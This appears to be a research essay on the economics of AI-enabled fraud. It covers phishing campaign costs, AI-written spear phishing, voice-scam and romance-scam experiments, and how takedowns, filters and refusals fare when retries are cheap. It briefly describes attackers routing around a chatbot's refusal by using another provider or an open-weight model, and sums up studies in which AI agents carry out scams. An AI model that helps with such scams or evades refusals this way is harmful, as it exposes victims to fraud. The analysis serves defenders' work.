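# How far takedowns, detection and refusals can limit AI misuse when attacks cost almost nothing to repeat

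## What an attack costs, and which costs AI has cut

Companies and governments mainly use takedowns, detection and refusals to try to stop people from misusing online services and AI models. A takedown removes a page, domain, server, account or service after someone has found it. Detection means picking out harmful messages, logins or requests, usually with software, so that a filter can block them. A refusal happens when an AI model declines a request, either because its developer trained it to or because a filter blocks the request first. None of these stops an attacker from trying again, so how much they achieve depends on what another try costs. Generative AI, which produces text, speech or images on request, has made some parts of another try very cheap but has hardly changed the cost of others.

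### One campaign from start to finish

Phishing is fraud by impersonation. The attacker sends a message that appears to come from a bank, an employer or a friend, to get the victim to hand over a password or money. As an ordinary example, suppose an attacker wants the logins of one mid-sized bank's customers. The attacker needs seven things.

1. A target list, meaning email addresses of people who probably bank there. Sellers of stolen data offer such lists, or the attacker collects names from public profiles.
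2. A message. The attacker writes it, copies an old one, pays a writer or asks an AI model.
3. A domain name that resembles the bank's, from a registrar or a reseller.
4. Hosting for a copy of the bank's login page. A hosting company rents out the space, and the page itself often comes ready-made from a criminal seller.
5. Accounts to send from, which the attacker registers, buys from a dealer or takes over from their owners.
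6. Somebody to deal with the victims who write back or hesitate. That has traditionally meant hired staff.
7. A way to cash out. The money has to land somewhere, typically at a cryptocurrency exchange or with a money mule, a person or account that receives stolen money and passes it on.

Few attackers do all of this alone. Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, describe a similar division of labour for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. One party supplies the phishing infrastructure, another the malicious code, and a third answers the victims' questions. Garg and Dev borrow the economist Hal Varian's point that a chain like this is only as reliable as its weakest link, and that every extra supplier makes it less reliable. Criminals therefore gain by doing more of the work themselves, and Garg and Dev expect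 AI to let them. Their position paper contains no measurements, but the prediction is easy to apply to the bank example. AI can write the message and talk to the victims, but even a very good model can't replace the domain registry or the bank.

Each email to a customer is an attempt, and all the attempts that share the login page, domain and sending accounts form a campaign. The attacker pays for the domain, hosting and page before sending the first email. These are fixed costs, because they stay the same whether the campaign sends a hundred emails or a hundred thousand. The marginal cost, or cost per attempt (*c*), is what one more email adds to the total, counting every input: the address, the text, staff time spent on people who reply, and a share of the cost of a sending account that the mail provider will eventually close.

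Suppose that on the second day a security firm working for the bank reports the page and the hosting company removes it. The attacker loses the domain, the hosting and perhaps the sending accounts, but keeps the list, the text, the files of the copied page and the mules. If the original setup cost $400 and replacing the lost parts costs $60, then the redeployment cost (*F*), the price of restarting a campaign after a removal or a ban, is $60. Defenders call this whack-a-mole because they have to find a new page and persuade a new host each time, while the attacker keeps most of the original investment.

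A blocked attacker can also switch to another tool, provider, country or kind of victim, which is called displacement. If one chatbot refuses to write the email, a competitor's chatbot may write it, and so may an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download and run without the developer's supervision. Displacement is easy where substitutes are plentiful. An input is a chokepoint when attackers need it, few suppliers control it and replacing it is slow or expensive. The account that receives the money could be a chokepoint, but the text of the email is not.

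### The price of a message

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures on AI-written phishing. Spear phishing is phishing written for one particular person. The researchers picked 200 public Instagram profiles at random from a pool of 10,000, collected up to 20 recent posts from each, and had five AI models turn the posts into 17,916 emails. Each email combined one of seven kinds of manipulation, such as a tempting offer, a scare or a romantic approach, with personal context such as the target's location or a recent event. Ten to fifteen posts per person supplied most of the useful detail.

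The researchers then had AI judges, which they checked against human annotators, score these emails alongside 3,937 real spear-phishing emails from an industry database. Depending on the model, 75% to 92% of the AI emails counted as personalised, compared with 8.6% of the real ones. The researchers also asked 70 people to rate how suspicious emails seemed on a five-point scale. Real phishing averaged 4.44 and AI phishing averaged 2.75, which was lower than the 3.11 average for genuine office emails.

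The raters in that last comparison were strangers to the people the emails addressed, and they saw screenshots without links or personal identifiers, so nobody clicked on anything. An old office email can look odd to a stranger too. The study shows that the emails look plausible, but it provides little evidence of how many targets would fall for them.

Pourabbas Vafa and her co-authors estimate that generating one email costs $0.002 to $0.004, but this doesn't match the prices they quote. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. At the paper's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the average GPT-4 email in its test costs about $0.012. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, since a cent is also next to nothing and the models tested are now old. A more important limitation is that the estimate covers only generation. The researchers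 sent no emails, so it excludes the cost of an email address, a sending account, a domain and a page behind the link. They conclude that the bottleneck moves from writing back to delivery, for example getting past spam filters.

AI saves an attacker almost nothing on ordinary mass phishing, because a script and a template could already send thousands of emails. It saves much more on tailored messages. Suppose a person earning $6 an hour needs ten minutes to write one, so the text costs $1, and everything else about the attempt costs two cents. If AI can write the text for about $0.004, which is 250 times cheaper, then *c*, the cost of the whole attempt, falls from $1.02 to about $0.024, which is about 40 times cheaper. Making the text free would cut *c* by only another sixth.

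Phishing messages that cost little to write can also be unconvincing. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey experiment on AI-written workplace phishing, starts from the observation that a message still has to fit the recipient's work and relationships, and that a wrong detail can expose it. Automated spear phishing carries this risk. In the Instagram study, only one or two details per email came from the target's life, and the models made up most of the other names and places.

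### The price of a conversation

Conversation used to need paid staff, so the possible saving is larger here. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested vishing, or phishing by phone, on 240 paid participants who played the secretary of a fictitious company. An AI system called each participant three times, and one of the calls tried to extract a secret, which was a fake password, social security number or direct number for the chief executive. In total, 124 participants (52%) gave the secret away. Warnings lowered the rate considerably, from 77% in the group without any warning to 33% in the group that had heard about earlier phone attacks on the company.

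The average malicious call cost $0.385, nearly three quarters of it for the synthetic voice. Dividing by the success rates gives $0.50 to $1.16 per secret obtained. This includes the phone line as well as generation, but not the list of people to call or anything an attacker must do with the secret afterwards. People role-playing with a made-up password also have little reason to guard it. The study had no human callers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the machine was better or worse than a call centre.

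Calls have probably become cheaper since. *VAmoS Part Deux* (September 2026), which tested voice agents on simulated customer-service calls, reports costs of $0.19 to $0.21 per call for three leading systems. That is about half the 2024 figure, but the comparison is rough because the calls differ in length and purpose. The costs are also for legitimate calls, not attempts to steal from a victim. The agents completed between 17% and 45% of the calls, depending on the system, and success fell from 56% when the customer had two requests to 24% when there were four.

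*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) covers more of the attack, since its agents had to finish the job on real websites, for instance by moving money at Bank of America. But a researcher played a credulous victim, so the experiment tests whether an agent can work the website, not whether people would believe it. The cost figures also leave out failed runs, which an attacker would have to pay for.

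One study directly compares AI with human operators in long-running scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends someone by text over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders, many of them trafficking survivors, from the Southeast Asian compounds that run these scams. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and building trust, which is mostly scripted texting.

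The researchers then tested the trust-building stage. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted with two partners without knowing that one was an AI agent, and on the last day each partner asked them to install a harmless app. 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) complied with the AI, and 18% (about four) with the human. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so they were much less skilled than professional scammers. The volunteers were told to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, and installing an app is a much smaller step than wiring one's savings. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are well behind current models. The experiment is decent evidence that AI can keep up a friendly relationship for a week, but it only weakly supports the claim that AI does better than a professional scammer.

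Gressel and colleagues give no cost per conversation, but the insiders they interviewed said the main barrier to full automation was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. All 34 insiders, interviewed from late 2024 onwards, reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to help workers translate, polish and draft replies. The team expects falling prices to lead to more automation, but not of the last stage, when the victim hands over the money. Compounds give that stage to their most skilled people because one mistake there can waste weeks of preparation.

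### What the loss figures show

Official statistics show the scale of the problem, but none of them isolates AI's share. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center at $20.877 billion in 2025, up 26% from 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, told Congress of 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses, according to the law firm Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The FTC attributes $3.5 billion of those losses to scammers who posed as someone else. The FBI and FTC totals should not be added together, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies and the two can overlap. Both totals are also far too low, because most victims never report. Adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimates that losses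 in 2024 were as much as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

For 2025, the FBI for the first time counted complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364, with $893 million in losses, about 4% of all reported losses. That share includes only cases where somebody noticed or suspected AI. The FBI thinks many victims don't realise that AI was used, and points to investment fraud, where complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. The 4% figure could also overstate AI's effect, since a scam that used AI might have worked just as well without it.

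In the FBI's breakdown by type of crime, phishing and spoofing drew the most complaints (191,561) but only $216 million in losses, a little over $1,100 per complaint. Investment fraud drew 72,984 complaints and $8.6 billion in losses, about $118,500 per complaint. The phishing figure understates the damage, because phishing is often the first step of a crime that the FBI files under another heading. Even so, the largest losses come from scams that require long persuasion, so the falling price of holding a conversation is more worrying than the falling price of generating text.

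### What an attacker still has to pay for

AI has made text almost free and conversation cheap. The attacker still needs the following:

- Delivery. Messages have to get past filters, from sending accounts that providers keep closing.
- Access to a capable model. The companies that sell it can refuse requests and ban customers, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model instead has to find the computing power.
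- Identities and phone numbers. Scam compounds buy identity documents to register the social media profiles from which they approach victims.
- Domain names and hosting. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a replica investment site, with its source code, costs a little over $200. The copy still needs an address and a server.
- Skilled people for the final stage of the most lucrative scams.
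- Cashing out. A stolen password or a trusting victim earns nothing until money reaches an account that the attacker can empty before the bank freezes it.

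## When an attack pays: the attacker's profit as costs fall

An attacker motivated by money keeps going as long as the attacks bring in more than they cost. AI has cut those costs, so a defence that once made an attack unprofitable may no longer do so, even if it still stops most attempts. The worked examples illustrate this with invented dollar figures, and only their relative sizes matter.

### Break-even for one attempt

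An attempt is profitable on average if *pv* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *v* is the value of a success to the attacker, and *c* is the cost per attempt. If one email in 1,000 succeeds and each success is worth $500, *pv* is $0.50, so the attacker profits on average if each email costs less than $0.50.

If a filter blocks a share *q* of the emails, the attacker still pays for the blocked ones, so average takings per email drop to (1 − *q*)*pv*. The attack stops being profitable once *q* exceeds 1 − *c*/(*pv*). The filter has to block more than 80% of emails if each costs $0.10, and more than 99.8% if each costs $0.001. A tailored email written by a person costs $1.02 and loses money here even without a filter, while one written by AI costs $0.024 and stays profitable until the filter blocks about 95%.

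Cheap attempts undermine deterrence, which means making attacks too unprofitable to try. They have much less effect on prevention, which means stopping the attempts that people still make. For example, a filter that blocks 95% of emails blocks the same share however little they cost to send.

An attacker facing a filter that blocks 95% of emails can get as many victims as before by sending twenty times as many emails, which is affordable at a tenth of a cent each. The filter stays effective only if something else limits how many emails the attacker can send, such as the supply of sending accounts or recipients.

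### How long a campaign has to last

Suppose a phishing page brings in *r* dollars a day and costs *F* dollars to replace after a takedown. Replacing it is profitable if the new page stays up for more than *F*/*r* days. If *r* is $200, a page that costs $20 to replace has to stay up for more than 2.4 hours. If automation cuts the replacement cost to $2, it only has to stay up for about 14 minutes. Very few defenders could take pages down fast enough to deter the attacker.

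Takedowns that don't deter an attacker may only raise the attacker's costs. Suppose the hosting company removes every page after six hours and the attacker puts the next one up immediately. The attacker uses four pages a day, which cost $80 at the old price or $8 at the new one, and still takes in $200. The bank's customers lose exactly as much as they would without takedowns. Automation has cut the cost that takedowns impose on the attacker by 90%.

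Takedowns help customers only when relaunching takes time. If the attacker needs two hours to set up each new page, the pages are live for six hours out of every eight, and income falls by a quarter, to $150 a day. The delay before a relaunch can therefore matter more than its price. The same is true when an AI provider bans an attacker's account. This assumes that money comes in evenly. If most victims click soon after the email arrives, the attacker recovers *F* even sooner than *F*/*r*.

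### Repeated attempts at one target

Cheap retries also raise an attacker's chance of getting through. If each attempt has chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 0.1%, ten attempts give the attacker a 1% chance, a hundred give 9.5% and a thousand give 63%. At a tenth of a cent each, a thousand attempts cost a dollar. Locking the attacker out after ten attempts keeps the chance at 1%, even if the system gets no better at recognising attacks.

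The assumption that attempts are independent is a big one. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) points out that today's mass attacks on a given target typically all fail or all succeed, because every copy tries the same thing. A thousand copies of an attempt with a 0.1% chance of success therefore still have a 0.1% chance between them. AI could vary the attempts, although rewording one trick a thousand times doesn't produce a thousand independent attempts. If the rewordings amount to 50 really different attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is about 5%, compared with 0.1% for a single attempt and 63% for a thousand independent ones.

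Most of Lohn's paper is about targets with several layers of defence. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *f*, and an attack must beat all of them, the chance of at least one breach in *N* independent attacks is 1 − (1 − *f*^*n*)^*N*. With ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance of a breach in five attacks is 0.1%. Each further layer of this kind more than halves an attack's chance of success, so the number of attacks needed for a breach grows exponentially with the number of layers. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential increases in attacks.

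Calling the extra defense "small" understates it. By the same formula, holding the risk at 0.1% against five million attacks takes about 27 layers instead of ten, or ten layers that each fail 11% of the time instead of 43%. A large company might manage that, but a retired person protected only by a mail filter, a browser warning and a bank's fraud department won't. The formula also assumes that the layers fail independently, and one reused password can let an attacker through several at once.

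Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a layer stays beaten once they have beaten it. This is much worse for the defender, because the number of attempts needed now grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Fifteen layers that each take about 20 tries fall after 285 attempts on average. The defender now depends on noticing the attacker along the way. If each attempt carries a 5% risk of detection, the chance that even one of 100,000 such attackers gets through unnoticed is below 5%. If the risk is 1%, the same formula implies that nearly 6% of them get through, or more than 5,000 attackers.

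The result depends on the defender removing each detected attacker and repairing every broken layer. If the defender only blocks the attempt, an attacker who learns from failed attempts can keep practicing without penalty.

### When the text is free and cashing out isn't

Suppose a campaign costs $100, of which content takes $60, accounts $5 and cashing out $35. If AI makes the content free, the total drops to $40, but cashing out still takes $35. Doubling the price of cashing out would now raise the attacker's total costs by 87.5%, compared with 35% before, so it looks like the obvious cost for defenders to target.

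But the attacker can also afford to pay more for whatever AI doesn't make cheaper, because each dollar saved on content is free to spend elsewhere. Say the campaign brings in $120. Before AI it made a profit of $20, which disappeared if the price of cashing out rose from $35 to $55. With free content the profit is $80, and the price has to reach $115 to eliminate it. A crackdown that raised the price of cashing out by 60% would have made the old campaign unprofitable, but the new one would still make $59.

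A real shortage affects attacks differently from a high price. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that if money mules are scarce, stealing more bank logins only makes each login worth less (quoted in *Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, Roitzsch's 2010 slides on one of Herley's papers). In that case, cheaper phishing produces a glut of logins, but the number of emptied accounts stays roughly the same because the supply of mules limits it.

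An attacker's suppliers have suppliers of their own. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, traces the supply chain of a spammer who sells knock-off handbags on Twitter. The spammer needs fake accounts, and whoever sells them needs proxy connections, people to solve the puzzles that keep out bots, and foreign SIM cards to receive verification texts. The spammer then needs a domain, hosting, a card processor and a factory. The paper argues that defenders should target these dependencies as well as protect users. This makes economic sense where a supplier is hard to replace. If the pressure only makes an input slightly more expensive, the attacker can cover the increase with the extra profit from falling costs.

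### Why most possible attacks never happen

People have made themselves easy targets for decades, mostly without being robbed. Florêncio and Herley (2013) try to explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a chapter in Schneier's *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III*. They cite a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, and estimates that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked in a given year. If attackers always found each person's weakest point, the hijacking rate should be much closer to the rate of password reuse.

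Their explanation is that criminals attack in bulk. An attacker chooses one method, uses it on a huge number of people and earns the average result:

gain = (1 − *s*) × (sum over all targets of chance of success × value) − cost of reaching them all

Here *s* is the chance that a bank or other company stops the fraud even after the victim has fallen for it. A careless person escapes harm as long as there are too few other careless people to make the campaign profitable. A determined attacker targeting one person can look for that person's weakest point, but doing this for everyone costs far too much.

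*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* argued in 2011 that knowing a dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. AI can now do this kind of job cheaply, as the Instagram study showed. Suppose one dog's name in 100,000 leads to a $2,000 theft, so a million names bring in $20,000. At 50 cents a name, the attacker spends $500,000 and loses $480,000, but at one cent a name, the attacker spends $10,000 and makes a $10,000 profit.

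Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people the attacker tries to reach, from attacks that need work on each target. Attacks of the second kind reach far fewer people, so they pay only if the targets are unusually valuable and visibly so. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) put well-researched spear phishing and the long correspondence of an advance-fee scam in this second group, but AI has made much of both scalable.

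In Herley's numbers, as Roitzsch presents them, targeting might multiply the success rate of a mass attack by 4.5, but the attacker could afford to spend only $0.00002 extra per recipient on it. An AI-written email at $0.002 costs a hundred times that, so AI personalisation doesn't pay for the cheapest kind of spam, where the average recipient is worth almost nothing. It starts to pay when recipients are worth more. If a generic email earns one cent on average, multiplying its success rate by 4.5 adds 3.5 cents, which covers the cost of AI-written text but not of a human writer.

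*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) sent emails to 101 volunteers and counted who clicked the link. Ordinary phishing emails got clicks from 12% of recipients, while fully automated AI emails and emails by human experts both got 54%, or 4.5 times as many. AI emails with some human help got 56%. With only 101 people spread over four groups, the tie between AI and experts may not be exact. The volunteers had also signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field. The study counted clicks, which do not necessarily lead to losses.

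Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. Such a multiple depends heavily on the starting profit, since a business that barely broke even can increase its profit fiftyfold and still earn little. Heiding and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Konradt and others, which suggested that phishing was generally so unprofitable that only very risk-loving people would do it.

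### What the Nigerian scammers were paying for

Some scam emails that offer a share of a dead official's millions mention Nigeria, even though the country is widely associated with this exact scam. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) argues that the scammer wants most people to dismiss the email. Sending it costs almost nothing, but corresponding with those who reply takes time, which is wasted if they get suspicious three weeks later. An absurd email puts such people off at the start.

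In the underlying model, a fraction *d* of the population is viable, meaning that they will hand over money. The scammer gains a net *G* from each viable target and loses *C* in wasted effort on each of the others, so talking to everybody is profitable only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If *G* is $2,000 and *C* is $20, about one person in 100 has to be viable. If *C* falls to $0.40, roughly what an AI phone call cost in the 2024 vishing experiment, one in 5,000 is enough.

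When contacting everyone isn't profitable, the scammer has to choose whom to target. Herley treats this as a classification problem, like a medical test that has to detect sick people without flagging healthy ones. In one worked example, the scammer can rank a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If 1% of people are viable and *G* is nine times *C*, the most profitable strategy targets 34% of the viable people and 1.3% of the rest, leaving about two thirds of the potential victims alone.

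On the same curve, if cheaper conversation cuts *C* to an eleventh, so that *G* is 99 times *C*, the best strategy covers 82% of the viable people and 18% of the rest. The number of victims rises by a factor of 2.4, but the number of people the scammer bothers rises by a factor of more than eleven, because each additional target is a worse prospect than the one before.

If *C* gets close to zero, the scammer no longer has a reason to send the absurd email. With a machine to handle the replies, the scammer should want as many as possible, and would write something plausible. One of Herley's proposed defences also gets weaker. Scam-baiters, who lead scammers on for fun, do damage by wasting their time, and Herley suggested planting fake targets on a large scale for the same purpose. That works much less well when a chatbot handles the replies, though the fakes could still clog up any stage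 that needs a human.

Cheap attempts also make it easier to get started. In another of Herley's examples, one attack in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20. A newcomer with $10,000 can afford 500 attacks and has a 60% chance of going broke before the first success, without knowing whether the cause was a bad plan or bad luck. At 20 cents an attack, the same 500 failures cost $100. The newcomer can keep going and learn which targets pay. Herley thought attackers would struggle to collect this data when victims are rare.

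Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects to Herley's theory because he counted the emails people send and had no data on which ones work. Perhaps beginners flood the web with the classic version because it's cheap, while a few better-written emails make most of the money. This is a reasonable objection to his explanation of the wording, but the cost argument doesn't depend on the wording being clever. The staffing of the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues described is better evidence that conversation was the expensive part.

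### Earning more from each victim

The calculations so far cut the attacker's costs and hold the value of a victim fixed, but AI may also raise that value. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack through a software flaw as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building a working attack. That cost used to be high, so attackers concentrated on popular software and attacked every victim in the same way, typically with ransomware. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could let them tailor the attack to each victim and target software that hardly anyone uses.

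To test tailoring, the researchers used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords for $1.50. An LLM found over 600, with fewer false alarms, for $60 to $100. A stronger model, reading each employee's mail as a whole, worked out that one of them was having an affair with a colleague, which no keyword search would find and an attacker could use for blackmail. Running that model on the full collection would have cost several thousand dollars. A search through a million random web images found 12 with sensitive financial information. At the paper's estimate of one cent per image searched, finding each of the 12 would cost more than $800.

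To test unpopular software, Carlini and colleagues gave an LLM the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were severe, for $270 in total. They call this prohibitively expensive, and note that companies with millions of users pay an average bounty of only $501 for a flaw of this type. That's not very convincing, because $270 works out at $90 per severe flaw, or about nine cents per user for an extension with close to 1,000 users. The $270 left out the expensive work. People had to check all 54 reports by hand, and the model couldn't produce working attacks.

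In an experiment with a bank website, the team simulated an attack in which an LLM operates a victim's logged-in banking session. The model filled in a $500 transfer for about $3, so an attacker would break even if one attempt in 167 went through. But the real site didn't have the flaw that the attack needs. It asks customers to confirm a transfer to a new recipient separately, which would have stopped the payment.

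The paper concluded in 2025 that all its attacks were probably too expensive to be profitable "*for now*". It also cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen 9- to 900-fold in three years. Even a ninefold drop would cut the cost of the severe flaw to $10 and of the bank transfer to 33 cents. The models in these experiments are now well behind the best, so some of the attacks have probably become profitable.

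Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers can tolerate a model's mistakes, which defenders tend to overlook. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. Unreliability is therefore a much smaller problem for an attacker than for a bank, except in the last stage of a romance scam.

### Harms that add up, and harms that need one success

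How useful a 90% filter is depends on the kind of harm. Each successful card fraud or ordinary phishing attack hurts one more person, so the total harm is roughly proportional to the number of successes. Other attacks do nearly all their damage the first time they work. For example, an intruder needs only one employee's login to copy a hospital's patient records, and a second login adds little.

Take 10,000 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each, and add a filter.

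| Share of attempts blocked | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |

Blocking half the attempts halves the harm when each successful attack adds to the total, but it does almost nothing for the hospital, where one success is enough. Even if 90% of attempts are blocked, the hospital will more likely than not lose its records. The same 90% filter is well worth having for a bank whose customers are the targets, because it prevents nine thefts out of ten. A phishing email can cause either kind of harm, depending on whether it reaches a private mailbox or a hospital administrator's.

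Deterrence is hardest where one success is enough, because the payoff tends to be large. If stolen records are worth $1 million to the attacker and an unblocked attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, each attempt is worth $1,000 on average. A filter would have to block 99.9% of attempts to discourage an attacker who pays a dollar for each. Against such attackers, limits on the number of tries, extra layers of defense and early detection do more than a somewhat better filter.

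Correlation between attempts matters more when a single success can do serious harm, as in a hospital breach. Suppose each of 10,000 attempts has a 0.1% chance of success. If they all share one trick, the expected number of successes is still ten, but usually every attempt fails, and in rare cases they all succeed. An insurer of bank customers can plan around the average, which is unchanged. For the hospital, the chance of a breach drops from near certainty to 0.1%, so it benefits greatly from a defence that recognises variants of a known trick.

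### Finite victims and attackers who don't count their money

Even when attempts are cheap, the supply of victims limits how many attacks are worth making. A bank has only so many customers, and the twentieth email to the same person is worth less than the first. Attackers also compete. Florêncio and Herley note that several may hit the same easy target and have to share the proceeds. Victims also get warier, as the effect of warnings in the vishing experiment suggests. As *c* falls, attackers should therefore move on to poorer and more suspicious targets until the last one barely covers the cost of attacking it. Attempts will grow faster than losses, as they did in Herley's example.

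Herley argued in 2016 that the cost of an attack can't be zero, because otherwise criminals would attack everyone all the time and spam would drown out all other traffic. He attributed most of the remaining cost to turning access into money. A botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

Attackers weigh costs against profits to some extent. Allodi and Massacci predicted that the high initial cost of building an attack on a software flaw would lead mass attackers to exploit only one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. A large set of recorded attacks supported this prediction. If AI cuts that initial cost, the same reasoning implies that attackers will exploit more flaws, and sooner.

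Many criminals, however, overestimate their profits. Herley calculated that someone who overestimates the density of victims tenfold, the gain fivefold and their own skill at choosing targets would earn almost 7,000 times less than expected. Such people lose money and should quit, but new ones keep arriving, and the people who sell them tools make money either way. When attempts cost little, unprofitable attackers can also continue for longer. Defences that only make an attack unprofitable will therefore deter fewer people than the break-even formula implies.

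Some attackers don't want money. Florêncio and Herley leave out those motivated by revenge, curiosity or the desire for fame, and Carlini and colleagues leave out governments, which can already pay for expert hackers. A stalker or a spy doesn't need to make money from an attack, so tighter controls on payments don't stop them, and they have no break-even point at which they give up. Falling costs still help them. A stalker who would once have given up guessing passwords after an evening can now leave the job to a machine, and only defences that stop the attempt itself will protect the victim.

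## Removing harmful pages and content

Several people have to act before a fake bank login page disappears. Usually a recipient first reports the email or a spam filter picks out the link. The report goes to the bank or to a clearing house such as PhishTank, where volunteers check that the page really is phishing. The bank then asks the hosting company to delete the page and, if the attacker bought a domain name for it, asks the registrar to suspend the name. Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, describe this process and explain why its length varies so much. Some hosts act immediately and others don't hurry, and bank staff may not know whom to contact or speak the right language. Afterwards the attacker puts the page up somewhere else, and the bank has to repeat the process.

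### Time online

If a page keeps disappearing and coming back, then in the long run

share of time online = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

Uptime is the average time from launch to removal, and downtime is the average time from removal to return. If a page stays up for 20 hours and the attacker needs 10 hours to replace it, a page is online 67% of the time. The bank can cut this to 50% by getting pages removed in 10 hours. A registrar can also cut it to 50% by making new customers wait, so that the return takes 20 hours instead of 10, even if removal still takes 20 hours.

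AI mainly shortens the time it takes to get a page back online after a takedown. It can rebuild the page for another brand, rewrite the message and fill in the next host's sign-up forms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that downtime falls from 10 hours to one. A page that stays up for 20 hours at a time is then online 95% of the time, up from 67%. Halving its uptime to 10 hours only reduces this to 91%, and to get back to 67%, the bank would need to have pages removed within two hours. Researchers have timed removals far more often than returns, so AI's real effect on downtime is still a guess.

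An attacker can also reduce downtime by running several pages at once. If each page is up for 20 hours and then down for 10, a single page is offline a third of the time, but three pages that go down independently are all offline at once less than 4% of the time.

The "rock-phish" gang was behind about half of the phishing reports that Moore and Clayton collected in spring 2007. It ran its fake bank sites on a pool of hijacked computers, and when a host disconnected one, the site switched to another. Defenders removed computers and domain names constantly for eight weeks, but the whole operation went offline only once. The gang replaced computers about as fast as it lost them. Daily removals and additions had a correlation of 0.74, and Moore and Clayton suspected that the gang had automated the job. For domain names, which the gang had to buy, the correlation was only 0.34. But the gang also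 bought new names while the old ones still worked, perhaps because spam filters had begun to block the old ones, so the lower correlation doesn't prove that buying names was slow.

Defenders can get slower when they have to clean the same page repeatedly. *Just Dork and Crawl* (2025) followed 346 pages on Indonesian websites that hackers had filled with illegal gambling content. The median time to the first clean-up was 33 hours, but the median rose to 47 hours when the researchers used each page's average time across all its clean-ups. The means were almost identical, at about 75 hours, so the slowdown was modest. Some pages counted as clean may only have been unreachable when the researchers' software checked them.

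### When the victims arrive

The share of time a phishing site spends online matters less if most victims come early. Moore and Clayton tested phishing sites twice an hour to see when they vanished. The 1,695 ordinary sites lasted 62 hours on average, but the median was 20 hours, because a minority stayed up for weeks, one of them for more than seventeen. These figures exclude sites that were already gone by the first check, so removal was somewhat faster than they suggest.

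Moore and Clayton estimated the number of victims from visitor statistics that some of the hijacked web servers had left open to the public. By their estimate, a site has 18 victims if it disappears within a day of being reported, and eight more for each further day. A site that lasts the average 62 hours therefore has about 30 victims, and removing it within a day would prevent 12 of those cases. The estimate is rough because only 20 sites had usable daily statistics, and because the researchers halved the number of responses after finding that about half of a sample of 414 were obvious fakes.

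*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had much better data. Many phishing pages load images or code from the website they imitate, so the imitated company can see who visits them. The study used these requests to track traffic to phishing pages that impersonated one large financial company from October 2018 to September 2019. The data covered about 39% of the known phishing hosts aimed at that company.

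On average, 21 hours passed between the first and last victim's visit, and defenders detected the attack about nine hours in. By then, 63% of the victims had already visited. Even if every page had been removed immediately on detection, only a little over a third of the victims would have been protected. Faster removal by hosts can't help the rest, who would need the page to be found sooner.

Browser warnings protected some of the later visitors without any help from the host. In browsers that show these warnings, phishing was less than half as effective as before two hours after detection, and less than 10% as effective after seven hours. Fraudulent transactions followed the victim's visit by about five days on average, so a bank that knows who visited the page can lock those accounts long after it's too late for removing the page to help.

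However, the attacks behind these averages varied widely. The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, and the biggest campaign ran for 259 days. A defender could halve the average removal time by removing thousands of small pages faster and still protect hardly anybody.

### How fast removal is now

Recent figures for the lifetime of phishing sites range from half an hour to four months, mainly because they measure different things.

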